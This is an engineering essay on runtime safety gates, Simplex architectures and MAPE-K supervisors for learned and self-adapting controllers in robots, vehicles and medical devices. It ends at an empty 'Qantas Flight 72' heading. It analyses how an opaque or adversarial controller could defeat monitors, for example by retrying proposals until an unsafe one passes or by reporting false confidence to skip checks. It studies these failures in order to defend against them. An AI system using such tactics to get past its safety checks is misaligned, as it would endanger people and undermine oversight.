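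In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report from a workshop of about thirty researchers, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe MAPE-K as a conceptual model that often supervises a system through "policy-level changes". They leave intercepting unsafe actions to a separate safety shell, which they would build as a software agent with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. They suggest that practitioners start with a planner, a safety shell and a MAPE-K supervisor. One of their cases, a robot for nuclear inspection, already has an independent safety system alongside its control software.

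For a learned controller, it makes sense to separate a slow loop, which can restart the controller, restore an older version or call a technician, from a small gate that checks the commands. The safety argument then depends only on the gate, provided the slow loop cannot change the gate's test, safe set or fallback. If it can, engineers have to verify the slow loop too.

### The no-bypass rule

The no-bypass rule comes from the proof's third premise, that the learned controller can reach the actuators only through the gate. Enforcing the rule requires separating the controller from the gate in devices, memory and processor time. Otherwise, even if the system diagram shows a single arrow from the gate to the motors, the controller might use a second device driver, overwrite the gate's memory or take up the gate's processor time.

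Engineers can get all of this by giving the gate its own computer, but a second computer adds size, weight and power consumption. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) instead puts both sides on one chip using a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides it into virtual machines. Neural networks run in one virtual machine under Linux, with the third-party code they usually need. The gate, the fallback and the software that operates the sensors and motors run in the other. The hypervisor assigns processors, memory and devices to each side. It also partitions the cache and reserves memory bandwidth so that heavy computation on one side does not slow the other.

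Their first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven horizontal arm keeps upright. The network had no direct access to any device in the control loop, so the trusted side read the angles, sent them to the network, and chose which command went to the motor. Every 2 milliseconds, the gate calculated an instability index from the two angles and their speeds. The index is 0 when the rod is still and upright, and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback should be able to recover it. The fallback took over when the index passed 1 and kept control until the index fell below 0.1. When the researchers pushed the rod hard, the network drove it towards falling, the fallback recovered it, and the network later resumed control.

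The gate also checked whether the network had delivered a fresh answer. This check mattered because the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips to the network took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available. Calculating the index never took more than 0.0004 milliseconds, so the trusted side had plenty of time to decide even when the network barely met its deadline.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that this gate tests only the current state, not the state that the proposed command would lead to, so one bad command could carry the rod beyond recovery before the next check. They left out the prediction because computing time was short, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Without the prediction, the induction proof doesn't hold, and the remaining evidence is a set of tests with one network. Those tests provide little information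 about the worst command that a different network might send, or that the same network might send after further learning.

The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself along about 20 metres of corridor. Its laser scanner and motors were connected to the trusted side's ports, and its camera and internet connection to the other side's. The two sides communicated through two one-way memory buffers. As the rover neared an obstacle, the gate capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the gate issued a stop command within a tenth of a second.

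They then simulated an attack by using the internet connection to double the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training. The gate slowed the rover in bends and whenever it came too close to the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision or an emergency stop. This is the closest the study comes to opaque adaptation, since the controller's behaviour changed after deployment and the gate had no information about the change. Otherwise, both networks were trained in simulation and stayed fixed, although Nesti and colleagues list training on the physical machine as a possible use of their design. The attack came through an input they had built for the purpose, so it tested the speed limits but not the hypervisor's isolation.

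The attack exposed a weakness that they do not discuss. They had checked the frontal distances at the rover's top speed of about 3 metres per second, but made the side distances smaller to avoid needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified the smaller distances by arguing that the network's last layer cannot output more than 1 metre per second. That limit holds for any weights, but not if something multiplies the output afterwards, as the attack did. Avoiding the side walls therefore depended on a property of the untrusted controller. A fixed speed cap on the trusted side would remove this dependence.

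The trusted side of the rover was also large, since it ran a stripped-down Linux and the robotics framework ROS 2, which Nesti and colleagues say sometimes behaved unexpectedly. The hypervisor can isolate this code from a learned controller, but it doesn't prevent errors in the code itself.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) warns that putting each component behind its own gate does not make the whole system safe, because the components interact. In a car with learned controllers for braking and steering, for example, the brake gate may assume that the wheels are straight, while the steering gate assumes that the tyres have their full grip. Each gate can then approve a command that is safe only if the other command is mild. The paper proposes contracts that state what each component assumes about the others and what it guarantees in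 return.

### A water heater and four types of adaptation

Diemert and Weber's 2022 paper sorts adaptations by their effect on safety and by what the safety case must then show. Its example is a heater that warms a stream of water to a temperature the operator sets. The hazard is water flowing out at more than 90 °C for more than 2 seconds. When the operator raises the setting, a managing system adjusts the heater's controller so that the water reaches the new temperature within a minute.

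| Type | What the managing system may do | Water heater example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Make changes that cannot affect safety | Any change to the controller, with an independent monitor that shuts the heater down |
| I | Choose among options that engineers have shown to be safe in all intended conditions | Ten controller settings, each analysed and simulated beforehand |
| II | Choose among options that are safe only under stated conditions | Ten settings, including an aggressive one for fast-flowing water below 2 °C |
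| III | Create new options during operation | A neural network whose weights and layers the managing system changes |

With Type II, the managing system must first gather evidence that the conditions hold, such as a long record of cold, fast inflow, and add it to the safety case. Type III demands the most because nobody can list every possible network in advance. The managing system therefore runs each candidate through a set of simulations before installing it, and stores the results as evidence. Diemert and Weber accept that some uncertainty about safety remains.

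They add a running check for the Type III heater. If the water spends too long within 5 percent of the limit, for instance 60 seconds in the past hour, the managing system resets the controller. This is useful as an early warning, but it isn't a gate, because a network could cause the hazard long before the count reached 60 seconds by taking the water from 85 to 95 °C in five seconds and holding it there for three.

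Adding an independent monitor changes the classification. The monitor measures the temperature of the outgoing water and, if it passes 90 °C, closes a valve and cuts the heater's power within 2 seconds. The network can have the same weights and update them in the same way, but its changes are now Type 0 because preventing the hazard no longer depends on the network. Diemert and Weber observe that the type of an adaptation depends on the role learning has in the system, not just on whether the system learns.

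Type 0 looks like the only type available for opaque adaptation. Types I and II require a list of options drawn up before deployment. Type III requires the managing system to assess each new network and withhold those it finds unsafe, which it can't do if the network rewrites its own weights without the system seeing the change. The safety case then can't rely on any claim about the network.

The safety argument must support two claims about the monitor. The first is that the monitor reliably measures the temperature and responds to it, with the thermometer, the decision, the valve and the power switch together taking no more than 2 seconds. The second is that nothing the network does can affect the monitor's ability to respond. The engineer has to show that the network cannot write to the monitor's memory, delay its program or reopen the valve. The network might also wear out the valve by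 repeatedly pushing the water temperature past 90 °C, since the valve would open and close each time. A complete argument would need a limit on how often that can happen, or a valve that locks shut until someone inspects the heater.

The definition of the hazard also needs scrutiny. The water level in the heater stays constant because inflow equals outflow. If the monitor closes only the outlet, water keeps coming in and the heater can overflow, a hazard that an analysis limited to temperature would omit.

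Diemert and Weber would probably recommend the independent monitor for a real heater. They explore the other types because the heater stands in for more complicated machines in which such a monitor isn't feasible or must adapt. Their example is a parcel robot. A thermometer can detect hot water without a model of the heater, but a monitor that keeps a robot on the pavement has to find the edge of the pavement, which is the problem the robot's learned software was meant to solve. They say they have tried the classification only on the water heater.

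### Looking for hazards in the loop itself

The managing system can cause accidents as well as prevent them. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, found that most earlier methods for analysing self-adaptive systems assumed that the managing system carries out its changes faithfully. They adapted a general method by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson that attributes accidents to failures of control and not only to broken parts.

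The analyst lists the hazards and diagrams which component controls which. For each control action, the analyst asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or lasted too long or not long enough, and then writes a scenario that could cause that fault. Diemert and Weber added a standard diagram of a MAPE-K loop and a checklist for each type of adaptation. In one of their scenarios for the water heater, the monitor is slow to record a change in the inflow, so the analyser chooses settings that suit the previous conditions and the water overheats. They found 8 potentially unsafe control actions in the heater and 45 in an underwater vehicle, for which they proposed 50 remedies.

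The checklist has an entry even for Type 0, because the software that collects data for the managing system might send so many requests that it starves a critical controller of processor time.

The method gives a designer a good list of questions to ask about each part of the loop, but how many hazards it misses is unknown. Diemert and Weber applied it themselves to three systems, including their own heater, and did not compare their results with those of other analysts or of the unmodified method.

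### MAPE-K loops in vehicles

Researchers on automated driving have proposed loops both beside the control path and as a replacement for the normal controller. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) divides the vehicle's computing into a nominal channel, which normally drives, and a safety supervisor channel. Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, count three MAPE-K loops in this design. The nominal channel is one loop, and the supervisor channel contains the other two, one that monitors the nominal channel and one that can drive the vehicle with reduced abilities. The supervisor's knowledge holds the safety constraints, and its analysis module decides which channel drives. The design closely resembles Simplex, with the reduced driving loop as the fallback.

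Nolte and colleagues object that the supervisor can apparently only switch between channels and cannot influence the nominal channel's decisions, so it could not, for instance, get a car with weak brakes to leave a longer gap. They contrast it with Carr's design, in which a MAPE-K loop runs in parallel with the driving functions and can influence them. Carr demonstrated that design in a simple simulation of only the car's forward motion. But Nolte and colleagues note that tactical decisions can take seconds, while critical errors need a much faster response, and conclude that a vehicle may need a fallback layer as well.

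Their objection about how well the car drives is fair. But a supervisor that can only switch has an advantage in limiting harm from an opaque controller, because its effect doesn't depend on how the controller responds to advice, which may change as the controller learns.

In *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry*, Berntzen, Fatima and Moonen (2026) moved the entire loop into the control cycle. Their small vehicle follows a painted line on the floor. Every 50 milliseconds it takes a colour and depth image, looks for the line and for obstacles, chooses what to do, and sets its wheel speeds. If the line has been missing for 0.6 seconds, the vehicle turns on the spot to look for it. If that fails, it drives back to a position from which it saw the line earlier and searches again. It gives up after three attempts.

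The researchers made the line disappear 119 times on three simulated courses. The vehicle found it again in 103 cases (86.6 percent), with a median recovery time of 3.26 seconds. Turning on the spot was enough in 34 of those cases. The success rate ranged from 77 percent on a smooth oval, where the line tended to leave the camera's view completely, to 92 percent on a course with narrow turns.

Berntzen and colleagues put the loop inside the control cycle because they judged that a separate manager would add too much delay and use too many resources on cheap hardware. They acknowledge that this gives up modularity, and they report no timings for a separate manager. Their vehicle shows that a full MAPE-K loop can run as often as the controller issues commands, as a gate must. But in this vehicle the loop is the controller. The obstacle-detecting neural network, line follower and recovery logic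 are all part of one Python program, with no trusted component between it and the wheels. The pendulum's gate was separate from the network and still ran 25 times as often, although it only had to evaluate a short formula and did not process camera images.

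## Why the learned controller can stay opaque, and on what conditions

The induction proof holds whatever proposes the commands, and that is the basic case for leaving the learned controller opaque.

The proof assumes that the state estimate never errs by more than a known limit and that the controller proposes one command per step. Real sensor errors occasionally exceed any limit, and many learned planners keep proposing candidates until one passes. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a version that allows for both. Their proof is the strongest available argument that the controller can stay opaque, and its assumptions show where opacity would matter.

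### A bound that holds for any controller

Wan and colleagues call a command viable if carrying it out breaks no rule and leaves the fallback able to take over. At each step, their gate computes a set of commands it certifies as viable. The gate passes the controller's proposal if it is in the set. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. The no-bypass rule applies throughout.

Suppose the monitor reports that the car is at distance 8 from the wall and approaching at speed 3, each with an error of at most 0.1. If these figures were exact, the car could safely hold any acceleration up to 0.14 for the next second. But the car may really be at distance 7.9 and speed 3.1, so the gate certifies only commands that are viable there too, which range from full braking to just short of coasting. From there, coasting for a second would bring the car to distance 4.8 at speed 3.1, whose square, 9.61, is slightly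 above the permitted 9.6. Of the commands the controller proposes, only those in the certified range reach the motor.

In the first part of Theorem 1, Wan and colleagues prove that, for a single step and the worst possible controller, the probability of carrying out a non-viable proposal equals the probability that the certified set contains a non-viable command. This holds because a non-viable proposal can reach the motor only if it is in the set, and if the set contains a non-viable command, the worst possible controller will propose it.

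The second part covers a whole mission of T steps. With a state estimate of the kind just described, it gives the bound

P(violation) ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η.

- Γ is the probability that, at any time during the mission, the true state lies outside the range that the monitor reported. In the example, the car might really be at distance 7.5.
- ε_t is the probability that, at step t, the gate certifies a command that is not viable for every state in the reported range.
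- η is the probability that the evidence from the design stage fails. For example, the brakes might not stop the car from a state in which engineers had certified that they would.

To prove the bound, suppose none of these failures occurs. Then at every step the true state is in the reported range, and every certified command is viable for all states in that range. The gate therefore either passes a viable command or calls the fallback in a state the fallback can handle, so the system breaks no rule. A violation thus requires at least one of the failures, and the probability of that is at most the sum of their probabilities.

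No term in the sum depends on the controller. Wan and colleagues allow the controller to have access to the true state and the sensor noise, read the certified set before proposing anything, and plan across the whole mission. The bound would stay the same even if a hostile controller replaced it halfway through. The bound therefore also covers a network that rewrites its own weights, which is a milder case. Wan and colleagues conclude that "the generator sits outside the safety case", where the generator is whatever proposes the commands.

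The ε terms add up quickly. At ten checks a second, an hour has 36,000 steps, so an error probability of one in a million per step contributes 0.036. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a gate that calculates the set by a fixed procedure without random sampling. Engineers can then prove once that the procedure is correct, which makes every ε zero and leaves Γ + η. If the sensors are also perfect, only η remains, which is the ordinary Simplex guarantee.

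Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem bounds only violations of the stated rules, and it covers a single gate, not several that interact. It also doesn't show whether a monitor with a small Γ exists for a given machine. That depends on what the machine's sensors can distinguish.

### Retries and statistical tests

Some gates estimate the risk of each proposed command, perhaps with random simulations or a second neural network, rather than calculating a set. They pass the commands that score well. If such a test passes an unsafe command 5 percent of the time, the risk for a single proposal is 5 percent.

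Now suppose the car is in a state where every command the controller might propose is unsafe, so the fallback ought to take over. The controller proposes a command, the gate rejects it, and the controller tries another. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that the gate rejects all n proposals is 0.95ⁿ, and the chance that at least one unsafe command gets through is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The probability is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. A controller can make repeated tries without being hostile, as a planner does when it samples 50 routes and takes the first approved one.

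The risk of allowing repeated tries depends on how the test's errors are related. If the test errs on either all the commands or none, 50 tries are no riskier than one. If its errors never coincide, the risk is 5 percent times the number of tries, so an unsafe command is certain to get through by the twentieth. Engineers could allow at most 50 tries and cut the test's error rate to 0.1 percent, which keeps the total risk at or below 5 percent in every case. But the trusted side would have to count the tries, and the risk would still add up from one control step to the next.

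The gate in the wall example also checks commands one at a time, but it compares each with the same fixed range. If the distance reading is wrong, the whole range may be wrong, but Γ already includes that error, so further proposals don't add new chances of error.

Retries are especially worrying with a controller that keeps learning. If training rewards progress towards a goal and the gate's test systematically misses some unsafe commands, those commands may earn more reward than the fallback. Training could then steer the controller towards them without anyone intending it. Wan and colleagues don't study this case separately, but their worst-case controller covers it.

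### When the gate relies on the controller

Many neural networks report a confidence figure with each output, but a high figure is not a safe reason to skip the resource-intensive check. Wan and colleagues point out that a controller that always reports maximum confidence would then bypass the check every time. A faulty update could have the same effect, because it can corrupt the confidence figure along with the commands.

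The gate may still use information from the controller, but only to become stricter. For instance, it can pass only commands that are both in its certified set and on a list the controller suggests. A false list can then block safe commands but can't let an unsafe one through. Nesti and colleagues' corridor rover slightly broke this rule, because its side distances relied on a limit built into the network's last layer.

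A gate can also depend on the controller through the data that engineers used to calibrate the gate. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, study a self-driving car among pedestrians. Conformal prediction, a standard method, uses recordings of how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths to find a radius that covers, say, 95 percent of cases. The car then stays at least that far from where pedestrians are predicted to be. But pedestrians react to cars, so if an update to the controller makes the car accelerate harder, they may hesitate or step back, and the old recordings no longer describe their behavior.

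They limit how much an update can alter the pedestrians' behaviour and add that amount to the radius. Suppose the recorded radius is 1.2 metres, and a change of 1 m/s² in the car's commands can shift a pedestrian by at most half a metre. An update that changes no command by more than 1 m/s² then needs a radius of 1.7 metres. The car drives with the new controller, collects new recordings and recalculates the radius. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) similarly corrects a safety threshold that is valid only for the controller used to calibrate it.

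This works for announced updates, but not when the controller adapts opaquely, because the supervisor doesn't know how much the commands changed. The remaining option is a radius large enough for any controller the car might have. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start with such a radius and then try to shrink it, but a gate for an opaque controller would have to keep it at full size.

Wan and colleagues state the general condition that the monitor's error limit must hold for every controller. A hard physical limit on sensor noise meets this condition because the noise doesn't depend on which controller chose the commands. If engineers calibrated the limit on one controller's trips, they need a further argument that it holds for other controllers.

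### When the controller relies on the gate

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial, error and reward. Engineers often keep a gate in place during training so that the errors do no damage. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gate need not reduce performance in the long run. The proof assumes a perfect gate, which blocks only commands that would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. The system then stays safe during training whatever sequence of controllers it runs, and the best controller trained behind the gate performs as well as the best safe controller, provided it runs behind the same gate afterwards.

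That last condition is important. Suppose a car speeds towards a wall, and the gate turns a proposal of full acceleration into gentle braking. The car's motion and the reward are the same as if the controller had proposed gentle braking, so training gives the controller no reason to prefer the safe proposal.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers in simulation and tested them with the gate on and off. They concluded that controllers "sometimes" become dependent on it. These are their success rates for one learning algorithm and a gate that simulates the fallback:

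| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with gate | Success without gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spacecraft docking in 2D | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Spacecraft docking in 2D | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Spacecraft docking in 3D | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Spacecraft docking in 3D | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Penalising interventions made controllers less likely to become dependent on them but didn't rule it out. Even with identical settings, whether a controller became dependent varied with the random seed used in training.

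A learned controller can depend almost totally on its safety filter. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to cross an arena with a safety filter in place. In the setup with three robots and four obstacles, a controller trained with one standard learning algorithm collided in 98.3 percent of episodes once they removed the filter. In their account, the algorithm overvalued unsafe proposals because the filter had hidden their consequences, and the controller had never learned how to get out of near-collisions because the filter had prevented them.

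Gadipudi and colleagues reduced collisions to 8 percent of episodes by training the controller only on the commands that the robots actually carried out. They then generated artificial near-collision states, calculated what the filter would do in each, and trained the controller to imitate it. With both changes, the robots had no collisions on the same task. The controller still had collisions in 7 percent of episodes when they used it for sixteen robots without retraining.

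None of this contradicts Theorem 1, which applies to a system with a working gate. But a gate failure is much more harmful when the controller depends on the gate. If a fault disabled the gate in one episode out of a hundred, then on the figures above the dependent controller would collide in about 1 percent of all episodes, compared with 0.08 percent for the controller that collides in 8 percent of unfiltered episodes. Testing a controller without the gate can therefore provide useful extra evidence, although the result may soon be out of date if the controller keeps learning.

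Training without the gate also has a drawback. In the experiments reported in *FAITH* (2026), it lowered task performance because the controller never adapted to the gate's interventions. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls it critical to use the same gate in training and deployment, because the controller then learns to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid unnecessary overrides. For most machines, training behind the gate with a penalty for interventions looks like a sensible compromise.

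### The price of a poor controller

According to Wan and colleagues, a poor controller makes the system use the fallback more often but does not make it less safe. In one pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the runtime-assurance layer intervened on 80.6 percent of steps. The pendulum stayed safe, but the learned system ended up behaving like a conventional controller, so learning added very little.

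Frequent fallback can also weaken the safety bound by raising η, which has to cover the controller most likely to make the fallback fail. Suppose the fallback fails once in 10,000 takeovers, independently each time. The risk of a failure during a mission is 0.0001 if the controller triggers the fallback once, and about 0.095 if it triggers it 1,000 times. Engineers who don't know how the controller will change have to assume the larger number, or make the fallback keep control after a set number of takeovers.

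The fallback may also cause harm that the constraint set leaves out, for instance if a drone hovers instead of delivering a parcel of medicine. In such cases, frequent fallback causes harm as well as reducing performance.

### Neural Simplex

If a poor controller mainly causes frequent fallback, retraining it behind the gate is an obvious remedy. Neural Simplex, which Phan and colleagues released in 2019 and published in revised form in 2020, is an early example. It keeps the usual gate and adds a way to retrain the network while the fallback is in control, along with a rule for returning control to the network.

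Phan and colleagues tested two such rules. The first simulates the plant under the network's control for several steps and returns control to the network if the gate would not intervene in that time. The second returns control once the plant is far enough from the edge of the safe set. For their simulated rover, this meant the nearest obstacle had to be at least 0.81 metres away, which ruled out another intervention for the next four steps whatever the network did.

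The second rule for returning control suits an opaque controller better because it doesn't require predicting what the network will do. The first rule does, so it needs an up-to-date copy of the network. If the copy is out of date, the system may return control too early, but the gate still checks the next command, so the only consequence is an extra switch.

While the fallback is in control, the network keeps outputting commands that never reach the motors. The system simulates one step of each command and stores the result as a training example, with a large penalty if the gate would have rejected the command. Phan and colleagues found that retraining worked better when they also collected examples while the network was in control, added random noise to the network's commands, and kept the examples from the original training. The network's weights changed only while the fallback was in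 control.

They chose penalties after comparing two ways to train a network to balance a pendulum. In one, the fallback's command replaced each unsafe proposal, both in the simulation and in the training data. Networks trained this way made an unsafe proposal in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Networks that learned from their own penalised proposals made none in 1,000 runs of 500 steps. Gadipudi and colleagues found the same dependence on the fallback years later.

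The rover had to reach a target in a field of 12 obstacles. Phan and colleagues ran it from 10,000 random starting points, and the fallback took over in 456 runs. It was in control for 70,974 steps, each of which produced one update to the network. They then tested four versions of the network, without the fallback, from the same 1,000 starting points:

| Updates | Runs with an unsafe proposal | Runs that timed out | Runs that reached the target |
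|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| About 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

The improvement was larger than that from 3 million further steps of ordinary training, but it wasn't steady. After 20,000 updates, the network made fewer unsafe proposals than at the start, but it timed out more often and earned a lower average reward. A gate that works for any controller is useful here because it also covers these intermediate versions, which nobody would have chosen to deploy.

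The second test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low, and the pump can't take insulin back, so the fallback switches the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test from 1,000 starting points, the original network made an unsafe proposal every time and the retrained one never did. They report only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers if every step under the fallback produces an update.

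The gate in this test guarded only against low blood sugar. A pump that stayed off permanently would satisfy that rule and still leave the patient with dangerously high blood sugar. Retraining prevented this in the simulation because the reward also penalised high levels, but the safety guarantee didn't cover them.

Neural Simplex supports leaving the controller outside the proof, since the gate used the same test throughout and no safety claim depended on successful retraining. However, the designers controlled the adaptation and had an accurate model of the plant, so the experiments don't test a controller that changes without warning or a gate whose model is wrong.

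### Whether updates require new checks

*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Wan and colleagues' paper from a month earlier. It argues that engineers should assess the controller, the monitor and the fallback together. When any of them changes, engineers should recheck how often the monitor misses danger, how quickly the system responds, and whether the fallback can still recover.

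Their main reason is that an updated controller may take the robot into new states. Suppose engineers measured the car's brakes only at speeds up to 3 because the old controller never went faster. The safe set allows speed 4 at distance 8, and the new controller enters that state. If the brakes are weaker at that speed, the formula was already wrong, but the old controller never exposed the error.

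Updating the controller can also change the signals a monitor uses. Some of the failure detectors Zhou and colleagues survey read a neural network's internal features, and new weights can change what those features mean. Zhou and colleagues also warn that frequent corrections can hide an unsafe controller because the log of executed commands looks fine, so engineers should record the proposed commands as well.

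The two papers disagree largely because they start from different premises:

| Premise | Wan and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What may change | Only the controller | Any part of the robot, including its safeguards |
| Monitor | Its error limit holds for every controller | It may be a learned detector calibrated on one version |
| Fallback | Its certificate covers every state in which the gate may call it | It may be learned, and may fail in new states |
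| Plant and surroundings | They stay within the certified model | They may drift outside it |

Wan and colleagues' conclusion follows from their premises, and Zhou and colleagues don't refute it. But Zhou and colleagues describe how engineers now build many robots, especially those that rely on cameras and learned models. Citing Theorem 1 as a reason to skip the checks after an update would be a mistake for such a robot. It is more reasonable for a machine like the water heater, whose thermometer and cut-off valve work the same way whatever the controller does.

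*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that if an updated component still meets its contract with the other components, engineers may need to recheck only that component. But a shift in operating conditions can invalidate the data behind a monitor's threshold even when the contracts stay the same. Rechecking only the updated component is practical for ordinary updates. When adaptation is opaque, though, nobody can show that the new version meets a demanding contract, so engineers designing the other components can assume only that the controller might send any command at any time, or none at all.

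Rechecking also requires knowing that an update has happened, and opaque adaptation happens without notice. If the monitor's calibration or the evidence for the fallback depends on the controller's behaviour, Zhou and colleagues' checks are necessary but impossible, and the controller shouldn't be running. It can stay opaque only if engineers have established the monitor's error limit, the plant model and the fallback for every state the gate permits, including states that no earlier controller visited.

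## What the monitor can and cannot know

A gate can work without information about what happens inside a learned controller, but it needs information about where the machine is and how the machine will respond to a command. In the wall example, the monitor simply reported "distance 8, speed 3" with an error of at most 0.1. On a real machine, that report comes from cameras, gyroscopes and pressure probes, and somebody has to justify the error limit.

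### Two states that look alike

Suppose the car is approaching the wall at speed 3 in fog, and the wall may be either 8 or 6 units away. If it is 8 units away, the car can safely coast for another second. If it is 6 units away, coasting would leave the car 3 units from the wall at speed 3, which is unsafe because the squared speed, 9, is more than twice the distance, 6. The gate should pass a command to coast in the first state and block it in the second, but it has only sensor readings taken in fog to tell the two apart.

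Wan and colleagues prove a limit on how well any gate can do this. Their Theorem 2 relates three quantities:

- α is the risk, the probability that the gate certifies an unsafe command when the wall is at 6.
- β is the lost usefulness, the probability that the gate fails to certify coasting when the wall is at 8.
- δ is the distinguishability of the two states. It is the most by which moving the wall from 8 to 6 can change the probability of any pattern in the gate's readings. It is 0 if the readings are equally likely in both states, and 1 if no reading can occur in both.

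The theorem is

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

With the wall at 8, the gate certifies coasting with probability 1 − β. Its decision depends only on its readings and perhaps some random draws, so moving the wall to 6 lowers that probability by at most δ. Certifying coasting is an error when the wall is at 6, so α is at least 1 − β − δ.

Suppose δ is 0.3 and the designers want the gate to allow coasting in 95 percent of the cases where it is safe. Then β is 0.05, and the risk is at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.65. If they require a risk of one in a thousand, the gate can allow coasting in at most 30.1 percent of the cases where it is safe. A better algorithm can't improve on these limits, because the proof holds however the gate processes its readings.

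The 65 percent figure applies only when the wall really is at 6, which may be rare, and the error does harm only if the controller then proposes to coast. The figure is therefore not the probability of a crash. But engineers have to assume that an opaque controller will propose to coast.

More readings help only if they carry information about the difference. For one common model of sensor noise, Wan and colleagues show that an upper limit on δ grows with the square root of the number of readings, so doubling that limit takes four times as many readings. If no sensor responds to the difference, as when a parked lorry hides any child standing behind it, δ stays at zero however long the gate waits.

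Wan and colleagues give three ways to deal with states that the gate can't tell apart:

- **Exclude the dangerous state at design time.** If the car runs on a fenced track where no wall can ever be 6 units away at that speed, the gate can ignore the possibility. The safety case then depends on the fence.
- **Pass only commands that are safe in both states.** At speed 3, braking at 46 percent of full strength or harder is safe with the wall at either distance. The car can slow down without the gate ever finding out where the wall is.
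- **Call the fallback.** The gate does this when no proposed command would be safe in both states. Engineers must have shown beforehand that the fallback works in both.

A designer who accepts a stated amount of risk has other options, but a gate that must allow for the worst case has only these. With the second and third, bad sensors make the car slower rather than less safe, as long as the range of states the monitor reports includes both distances.

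### Risk per decision and risk per hour

That range may occasionally miss the true state, and this risk adds up as the gate's errors do. At ten decisions a second, a limit of one in a million per decision again comes to 0.036 expected misses an hour, or 0.36 over a ten-hour day. To keep the hourly total to one in a million, engineers would need a limit of about 3 in 100 billion per decision. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take roughly three million hours without a miss.

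The sum is an upper limit, and the true risk may be much lower because errors cluster. If fog hides the wall for a minute, that one event may make the monitor wrong 600 times in a row. The Γ in Wan and colleagues' safety bound covers the whole mission at once, which avoids the sum, but engineers then need an argument about how the noise behaves throughout.

A similar problem arises when the state consists of many numbers. Suppose a monitor reports 13 quantities, each with a range that contains the true value 95 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, all 13 ranges are right together only 51 percent of the time, so the gate needs one range for the whole state.

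### Errors with a common cause

Engineers usually guard against a bad sensor by adding another. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if heavy rain causes most of the misses in both, they may miss it together almost one time in a thousand. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines with learned controllers, warns that a shared failure in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the gate's permission and the assumptions behind the fallback.

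A MAPE-K loop is particularly exposed to errors in its knowledge because all four steps share it. Suppose a neural network turns camera images into a list of obstacles in the shared knowledge and misses a pedestrian. The learned controller steers towards the pedestrian. The monitor reports a clear road, the analyser correctly calculates that driving down a clear road is safe, and the executor forwards the command. Every step has worked as the engineers verified it. A second analyser with different code would make the same mistake because it would read the same list.

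This is why the gate needs its own sensors and protected knowledge, but independent measurements are often hard to get. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) notes that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks.

If the gate has to use learned perception, engineers can try to bound its error. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) assumes that an attacker may alter the network's input by a limited amount. It uses neural-network verification tools to calculate the resulting uncertainty about the state, and a safety filter then allows for that uncertainty. These tools need the network's current weights, so if the network keeps learning without the supervisor seeing the changes, the calculation applies to an old version.

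The method in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) corrects errors in a perception network's output while the system runs, but only for environmental factors that experts have named in advance. They might list fog and low sun, for instance, but forget reflections in a shop window.

Gates also differ in how well they tolerate bad data. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) added noise to the obstacle distances that a simulated humanoid robot's safety filter received, without changing the simulated world. A filter that steers the robot away from obstacles as if they repelled it had many more collisions even at low and medium noise, while one based on barrier constraints stayed relatively stable. Delaying the obstacle data instead also affected safety, but the filters' collision counts were closer together.

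### Qantas Flight 72

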